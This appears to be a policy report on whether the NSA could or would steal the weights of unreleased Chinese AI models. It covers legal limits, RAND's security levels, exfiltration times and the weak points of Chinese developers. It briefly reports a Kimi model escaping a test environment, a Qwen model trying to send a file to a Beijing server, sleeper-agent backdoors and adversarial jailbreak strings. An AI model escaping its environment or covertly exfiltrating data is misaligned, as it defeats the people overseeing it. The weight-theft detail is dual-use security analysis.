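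### How far behind Chinese models are

Stealing a model is most useful to a country that has nothing as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Lohn's testimony put the gap at about half a year. A Chinese blogger, in a post that ChinaTalk translated as *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, writes that his compatriots argue over whether the gap is six months or four.

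These estimates agree more closely than the evidence behind them justifies. Epoch's average is based on public test results, so it covers only released models, and it predates this year's strongest Chinese models. The blogger's estimate isn't based on any measurements. An intelligence agency couldn't use any of the three to determine how a secret Chinese model would compare with the models that OpenAI or Anthropic use internally.

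The gap also depends heavily on the task. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a similar test of scientific work, it scored 38.1 per cent and Astra scored 68.1. On ExploitGym, which tests hacking ability, it scored 20.7 per cent and Astra scored 42.4. Moonshot had removed cyber data from the model's training data, so the ExploitGym gap probably overstates how far Chinese developers trail in hacking.

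The benchmark scores companies publish are not reliable to within a few points. Moonshot reported Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Alibaba's charts, as Stan describes them, show Opus more than seven points behind Kimi K3.1 on the same test. In a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, which is harder for a developer to influence, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, according to IT之家.

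Even if Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, stealing one before its release would seldom give the United States a model better than the newest American one. With a six-month lag, a model the NSA copied two months before release would match what American companies had released four months earlier. To get ahead, the agency would have to take a model more than six months before release, and developers seldom leave a finished model unused for that long. A stolen model would be worth more if it came from a Chinese breakthrough or was exceptionally good at one thing, such as finding flaws in software.

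### Warning and testing

The United States would like to know about the next R1 before its release. Stealing the weights would give it a few weeks' or months' warning, but so would copying an email with the model's test scores, which is far easier. Advance warning will become more valuable if more developers follow Alibaba, because the public will then learn less about Chinese models even after their release. Beijing's new export register could also become a useful target. Exporters give the recipient, intended use and secrecy grade of their technology on the registration form, so the commerce ministry will hold in one place information now spread across many companies.

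An agency may also want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Governments can already find this out for published models. Ding and Anderson mention that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. Published models also pose a more immediate danger than secret ones, because criminals can download them. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

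Closed models are harder to examine. A tester who sends questions to Alibaba's servers sees only the answers that the company's filters let through, and Alibaba can read the questions, which may reveal what American officials worry about. Someone with the weights can test the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing requests, which gives a better idea of the worst it could do. Such testing is the strongest legitimate reason for wanting the weights of a model like Qwen4-Max, and it will become stronger if Chinese models catch up in hacking or biology.

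Having a model's weights also makes it easier to look for behaviour that its developer has hidden or does not know about. Stan recounts that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said a published Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere could run the test because the weights were public. Such checks also matter outside China, because Japan's Rakuten and Singapore's national Sea-Lion project have built models on top of Chinese ones.

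Having the weights does not guarantee finding a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write unsafe code when the prompt stated a particular year, and standard safety training did not remove that response. An examiner who did not know the trigger could easily miss the behaviour. A stolen copy can also become outdated, because the developer can replace the model on its servers at any time.

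### Learning from Chinese methods

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals and have worked hard to do without them. DeepSeek says its V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion at a time to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. Methods like these would save American companies money too.

Much of this work is already public. DeepSeek published a technical report with the model. It has also released the software that runs its models on Huawei's chips, under a licence that lets others adapt it, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. The release leaves out some parts that a full online service needs, but a competent engineering team could write them.

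DeepSeek's training code and records of failed experiments would reveal more about how it trains its models than its weights would. Weights are the result of training and reveal little about the methods that produced them. But the NSA does not build leading AI models, so better training methods would be useful mainly to American AI companies. Passing the methods to those companies would conflict with American rules more directly than any of the other uses.

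### Preparing sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not let a rival take a decisive lead in AI. If one side seemed close, others would disable its project, first by covertly interfering with training and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It deters only if each side can see roughly how far the other has got, a point the AI Frontiers commentary disputes.

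For interfering with a model's development, a checkpoint taken during training would be more useful than the finished model. American specialists could test it and estimate how strong the final model would be while there was still time to act. A finished model would arrive too late for that and would not help anyone reach the computers training its successor.

The weights could also help an agency sabotage a model already in use. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 how to use open models' weights to compute strings of text that made the models answer requests they should have refused. Many of the strings also worked on closed chatbots. An agency could look for inputs that make a Chinese military system fail in a similar way. But if the army built that system on a published model, the agency could start from the public copy, and the inputs it found might well work on the military system too.

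While China trails, Beijing has a stronger case for sabotage than Washington, because the leading side is more likely to reach a decisive advantage. But if Beijing discovered an American operation to copy model weights, it would have trouble telling the theft from preparation for an attack, because an intruder who can read the machines that store the weights may also be able to alter or delete them. The NSA's access to Huawei's equipment, for example, could have served for both spying and attack.

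### American rules on foreign trade secrets

American rules allow the NSA to steal a foreign company's secrets, but only for certain reasons. In January 2014 Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which permitted the collection of foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. It banned collecting them to give American companies a commercial advantage, a position the White House repeated two months later regarding Huawei. Under a footnote to the directive, identifying breaches of trade rules or sanctions did not count as seeking commercial advantage, so the agency would have been allowed to search DeepSeek's files for evidence of smuggled chips.

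Joe Biden revoked most of the directive in October 2022. On the same day he signed Executive Order 14086, which contains nearly the same rule on trade secrets. The order appears to still be in force. Donald Trump did not include it among the Biden orders he revoked on returning to office in January 2025, and the European Union relies on it for an agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States. A president could change it without asking Congress, however.

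Under the order, finding out whether Qwen4-Max could attack American power stations would almost certainly be a permitted purpose for copying it. The order also requires agencies to consider less intrusive sources first, including public ones, and to prefer them where suitable. This requirement is a good legal argument against breaking into a company for a model that will be free to download in two weeks, but a weaker one if the developer never releases its models.

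The order covers only signals intelligence, so it would not apply if the CIA recruited an engineer to carry a copy of the weights out by hand, or if the military sabotaged a training run. Prosecutors use the Economic Espionage Act, the criminal law on trade secrets, against people who steal American technology for China, but the act exempts otherwise lawful activity by US government bodies.

Critics, including Goldsmith in his charge of hairsplitting over Huawei, doubt that the line between security and commerce holds in practice. In September 2014 The Intercept published a leaked 2009 review in which American intelligence officials imagined the world of 2025, including a scenario where foreign companies had overtaken American ones in technology. The review proposed gathering proprietary information by hacking and other methods, and in one example analysts would then consider how the findings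 could help American industry. The office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the review was an exercise, not policy. That may be true, and the review is no evidence that anyone carried out the idea, but it suggests that some officials thought the rule could be relaxed if the United States fell behind.

The rule is harder to apply to AI than it was to routers. American officials now describe leadership in AI as a matter of national security in itself, and American companies provide that leadership. If keeping ahead of China counts as protecting national security, almost anything that helps OpenAI or Anthropic could count too. Xi Jinping does not separate commercial interests from national security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which he said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

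Studying the weights would also blur the line. The people best able to examine a stolen Chinese model work at the American companies that compete with its developer, and the NSA might well want their help. Engineers who had spent a month studying Alibaba's weights for the government would still know what they had learned when they returned to their companies. The agency could use its own staff or a government laboratory instead, but would give up some expertise. Outsiders could not check which it had chosen.

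## What copying unreleased Chinese weights would involve

To copy an unreleased Chinese model, an agency would have to reach the machines that hold the weights and then move a very large file out of the developer's network. Outsiders can estimate how long the transfer would take because it depends mainly on the model's size and the connection speed.

### The size of the file

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte (1 TB, or 1,000 GB), about seven times the 140 GB that CVERC accused the NSA of stealing from all of China. A byte has eight bits, so copying the weights means moving 8 trillion bits. That takes about nine days at 10 megabits per second, the speed of a slow home connection, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

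DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a good example because it is the predecessor of the unreleased V4.1-Pro. NVIDIA (2026) lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek divided most of them into groups called experts, only a few of which are used for any one word. It stores each expert parameter in four bits, or half a byte, and most of the others in a full byte, so the weights must take up between 0.8 and 1.6 TB. The total is probably close to the lower end, since experts usually hold the great majority of the parameters in such models.

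| Model | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 9 days | 22 hours |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, if every parameter took half a byte | 0.8 TB | 7 days | 18 hours |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, if every parameter took one byte | 1.6 TB | 15 days | 36 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, if every parameter took one byte | 2.8 TB | 26 days | 62 hours |

A checkpoint saved to resume training can be several times larger than the weights alone, because it also includes statistics the training program keeps for every parameter. A thief who only wanted to run the model would not need those statistics.

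A week or two is a short time for hackers who, by CNCERT's account, spent more than two years on the National Time Service Center. The risk is that someone notices. DeepSeek put V4-Pro on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, on the day NVIDIA gives as its release date, so it must itself have sent a file of about this size to a foreign server. At a company that publishes its models, an unfamiliar destination is more suspicious than a large transfer.

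Developers can also upload a model to Hugging Face privately and make it public later. An American company would then hold a copy before release, and the US government might have a legal way to demand it, though anyone could download the model within days anyway.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard reference on protecting weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from using stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a developer at that level should be able to keep out.

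| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Extra login checks, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying them difficult; two independent layers of security |
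| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The United States clearly belongs among the most capable states. RAND illustrates the scale of state hacking with leaked documents that record 231 American cyber operations in 2011. Most would presumably fall under the fourth level, because RAND reserves the fifth for the few operations a state cares about most.

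RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that standard commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Work since then suggests that the fifth level is still mostly a plan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues drafted a first version of a standard for it in May 2026 (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a building designed to meet it, with one-way data links. The design limits connectivity and prevents engineers from freely changing the software.

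If RAND is right, no Chinese developer could count on keeping the NSA out once the agency made it one of its top few priorities. But RAND's experts disagreed most about this kind of attacker. Some thought the third level would stop anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most such operations never become public, so readers cannot check much of the evidence.

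RAND's estimates of how easily each method works are for attacks on an average technology company with only first-level security. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them out. A high score is therefore better evidence of success in the first three of the four steps towards stealing a model than in the last.

Limiting how much data can leave the storage system is the most direct defence against the last step. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to move, and by then many Chinese developers would have published the model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would disrupt normal business.

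How busy the system is may explain part of the disagreement. A token of text is about four bytes, so a service that writes a billion tokens a day sends out about 4 GB, which needs less than half a megabit per second. A strict limit on outbound data would hardly affect it. At a trillion tokens a day, the service would send out about 4 TB, more than the weights of any model in the table, so a limit high enough to allow that traffic would not stop a thief. An unreleased model has no customers, so its developer could set a very low limit.

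### Applying the levels to Chinese developers

RAND wrote with American companies in mind, but much of its analysis is about machines and software, so it also applies to Chinese developers. They too store weights in large files, give some employees access to them and run software with undiscovered flaws. They also face the same trade-off between security and research speed.

RAND assumed that a model must usually be online because customers use it over the internet. That is true of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, but it need not be true of an unreleased model, which a developer could keep on an isolated network during training. Whether any Chinese developer does this isn't public. Isolation is inconvenient because researchers want to work on the model from their desks, and the Equation Group's Fanny program showed that isolation does not fully protect a model.

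Methods that need people on site, such as bribing an engineer, would work less well in China because of its heavy surveillance. Beijing has also tried to limit foreign contacts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might divulge secrets.

State protection could also include technical help, such as warnings about foreign hackers or inspections of a company's network. How much of this help leading developers receive is not public. Close ties to the state can also make theft easier, because a ministry or army institute that held a copy of an unreleased model would be another place to steal it from. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of the weights as one route to theft.

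RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, which had both already given copies to outsiders. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Chinese developers share models early too. DeepSeek had reportedly optimised V4 for Huawei's chips by the time it was released, so Huawei's engineers may well have had a copy beforehand. If they did, the weights of an unreleased Chinese model were on the network of a company that the NSA had broken into before.

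Publishing models probably also affects how carefully companies guard them. An AI safety newsletter describes most known frontier Chinese models as "completely open weight and unprotected" (multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*). There is no reason to guard a file that anyone can download, so this is not evidence of poor security. But a company that needs to keep weights secret for only a few weeks has less reason to pay for the third or fourth security level.

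Alibaba should have far more security staff than a start-up, because it runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and has long had to protect other companies' data. It also has the strongest commercial reason to protect Qwen4-Max, since it sells access to the model. The weights that stay secret longest are therefore probably among the best guarded in China.

Even so, experienced companies can be careless. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops. This practice would fail RAND's second security level. The speaker meant AI laboratories in general, but there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese ones to be stricter.

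Know-how needs different protection from weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, whereas someone can pass on a research idea in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen. Stealing an idea also doesn't require copying a large file. According to IAPS, an intruder in OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 exposed details of how the company's AI systems were designed, though nobody reported that weights were taken. A similar intrusion would be enough for an agency that mainly wants to know what a Chinese company is working on.

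### DeepSeek's open database, smuggled chips and rented computers

The clearest public evidence of poor security at a Chinese AI developer dates from January 2025, when the cloud security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet with no password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for connecting to other systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

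An open database is a failure at RAND's first security level. DeepSeek's was exposed in the month the company became world-famous, when its staff must have been overwhelmed, so the lapse may be weak evidence of its security now. Wiz did not report finding any weights in the database. But an intelligence agency watching DeepSeek at the time could have found the same records and kept quiet.

Foreign hardware is another possible weakness. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips DeepSeek reportedly used for its next model were first installed in data centres in other countries. After inspectors had seen them there, smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Many people handle smuggled hardware along the way, and the buyer can hardly ask Nvidia to check it. The NSA has reportedly planted back doors in other electronics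 on their way to targets, but there is no public evidence that it has done so in smuggled AI chips. Tampering with a few servers would also not necessarily give it a way to get data out.

Renting computers abroad exposes the weights more directly, because the weights must be on the machines that train or run the model. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that they could not buy at home. Local companies often own these data centres, and the host governments may be willing to work with Washington. An American agency would also find it easier to recruit a technician there than in China.

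Training in Southeast Asia could matter more than anything Beijing does to protect laboratories at home, because Alibaba and ByteDance are among the companies that keep their best models private. Their weights could still be encrypted between jobs, and a company worried about spies might do only its less sensitive work abroad. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, although an American official had said months earlier that the company was seeking remote access to chips in Southeast Asia.

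### Beijing's break with American products

China has spent years replacing American technology in sensitive networks, and in January 2026 it went further. Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) reported that authorities had told companies to drop products from about a dozen foreign suppliers, in case the software sent confidential data abroad. *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026) described a directive that gave companies until the end of June to find Chinese replacements. In a related notice dated 19 December 2025, a securities regulator accused the American company Palo Alto Networks of having a background in Western intelligence. The authorities offered no evidence of such ties.

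Security software is a sensible place for an intruder to start because it can reach many machines, and firewalls sit where a network meets the internet. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* also lists VMware among the banned firms. VMware's software runs many virtual computers on one server, so an intruder who controlled it could reach all of them. The list also includes Wiz, which had found DeepSeek's open database a year earlier.

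The ban probably changed less than the number of companies it named suggests. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty told Lee they did not sell products in China. Others had more to lose, such as VMware's owner, Broadcom, which has six offices in China according to Chinascope's *Beijing Orders Domestic Chinese Companies Stop Using U.S. and Israeli Cybersecurity Software*. Reuters could not establish how many companies received the instruction, and nobody has reported whether AI developers did. A notice from a securities regulator would most likely go to financial firms, which might include the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek.

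Chinese products have flaws too, as NightEagle's reported attack through one of them suggests. Switching to Chinese suppliers removes the risk that Washington will press an American company for help, and makes the flaws the NSA has already collected in American products less useful. The agency would then have to study Chinese products, as it did with Huawei's routers. Flaws might also last longer in software that fewer people outside China examine.

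Beijing is also suspicious of Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Stratfor's *China Bans U.S. and Israeli Cybersecurity Products, Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) reported a ban on the more powerful H200 in the same week as the software instruction. Lohn told the congressional commission that, by April 2026, China had not bought any of the chips Washington had newly allowed it to buy. He attributed this to Beijing's wish to promote its own chip industry, and also mentioned fear that Washington could cut off supplies in a crisis.

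American lawmakers have given Beijing a reason for its suspicion of American chips. A bill introduced in 2025 would collect information about where exported chips are, and Lohn expects more like it. A location check would not copy weights, but it would reveal something about the chip's owner. Leading Chinese developers still use Nvidia's chips, reportedly smuggled ones in some cases, so for them the performance gain seems to outweigh the risk.

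### The NSA's hacking unit in 2026

The NSA, which would carry out such an operation, has had a difficult two years. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Timothy Haugh, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, and his deputy at the NSA. William Hartman was acting head of both for almost a year, until the Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd in March 2026, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*. Rudd had spent most of his career in special operations. DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026) reported that he took over while Cyber Command was supporting the war against Iran. The war needed the same people as work on China.

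The NSA also lost staff. AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command and NSA Positioned To Persevere Personnel Cuts* quotes Hartman as saying that the agency normally loses about 7 per cent of its workforce to retirement each year and now faced a cut of 8 per cent in 90 days. By December 2025 it had met a target of 2,000 departures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025), and morale was low. Defense One (2025) cites a Maryland state estimate of 39,000 staff, which would make the loss about 5 per cent. Breaking into a well-defended network depends on a small number of experienced people, so who left matters more than the percentage, but the reports do not show how many of those people left.

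Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, have since begun to rebuild the hacking unit. In a 2016 reorganisation, the NSA dropped the name Tailored Access Operations and spread the unit's members across the agency. It restored the name in July 2026, as Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*. A former employee told him that the reorganisation had separated the people who write hacking tools from those who use them. Stealing a model from a careful developer would probably require tools made for that one network, so reuniting the two groups could make such a theft considerably easier.

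In August the NSA invited former TAO members, possibly hundreds of them, to a reunion at Fort Meade, partly in the hope of hiring them back (Matishak, 2026, *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*). A former official told The Washington Post that the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*.

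The reorganisation that Rudd announced in September goes much further. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) lists new centres for China, AI, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. TAO belongs to the global intelligence centre. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of the Post's article, adds that TAO was due to receive a significantly larger budget from 1 October. Rudd aimed to have the new structure fully working by mid-January 2027. Officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders expected the speed of the change to "break things".

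Chinese AI developers are relevant to both the new China centre and the new AI centre, and it is unclear which would ask TAO for a model's weights. None of the reports mentions the developers as targets. In the short term, staff losses and upheaval probably make a difficult new operation less likely to succeed, but they would have less effect on the NSA's existing access. Over several years, more money and a reunited hacking unit should strengthen the agency.

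Whether the NSA would try to copy a Chinese model's weights depends on its priorities as well as its money and staff. It might make a top priority of a withheld model that was unusually good at hacking, but hardly of one that will soon be free to download, given everything else the United States wants to know about China's military and leaders.

### AI as a hacking tool

Infobae reports that the NSA used Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model for finding software flaws, despite a Pentagon ban on the company. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Anthropic sent engineers to the agency in June 2026 to adapt Mythos to particular tasks. If so, engineers from one of China's main AI competitors were already working with the agency that would handle a stolen Chinese model.

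In August a senior official said that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The remark concerned a voluntary government programme for testing models, so the official most likely meant models from companies willing to take part. Officials also previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that stresses offensive operations and the use of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*).

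Army Cyber Command began building AI agents for its own work in April 2026. Its commander, Christopher Eubank, said it was applying them to missions to run, defend "or attack the network", with humans checking all their work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). These checks probably slow the agents down, but an unsupervised agent that made a mistake inside a Chinese company could expose the whole operation.

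Some of the best public evidence of what such models can do comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which in April 2026 tested an early version of Mythos on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over completely. The model finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts. This suggests that a model can now handle much of the slow work between a first foothold and the important servers, the stage that CVERC described at the university in Xi'an. The network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could get through a well-guarded laboratory unnoticed.

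Defenders can run the same test on their own networks with a model and fix whatever it finds. American AI companies do not offer their services in China, so Chinese developers would mostly have to rely on Chinese models. Moonshot's unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro would be an obvious choice. Because Chinese models lag behind American ones, the NSA might still find flaws that a Chinese security team could not.

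Lohn warns that AI threatens the usual strategy of layering many imperfect protections, on which RAND's levels also rely. Layering works when each attacker tries only a few routes, but an AI system can keep probing until it finds the holes. AI can also help attackers work backwards from a software update to the flaw it fixes, then use that flaw against anyone slow to install the update. Lohn was worried about Chinese attacks on American networks, but a Chinese laboratory that delays its updates would have the same problem. But when American companies use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used free software, Chinese users get the fixes too.

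Lohn thinks it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. AI should help an intruder least with the final step, moving the weights out, because it does not reduce the amount of data or speed up the connection. AI systems can also watch for unusual transfers around the clock, so better AI could make weights easier to reach but harder to remove undetected from a developer that monitors its outgoing traffic.
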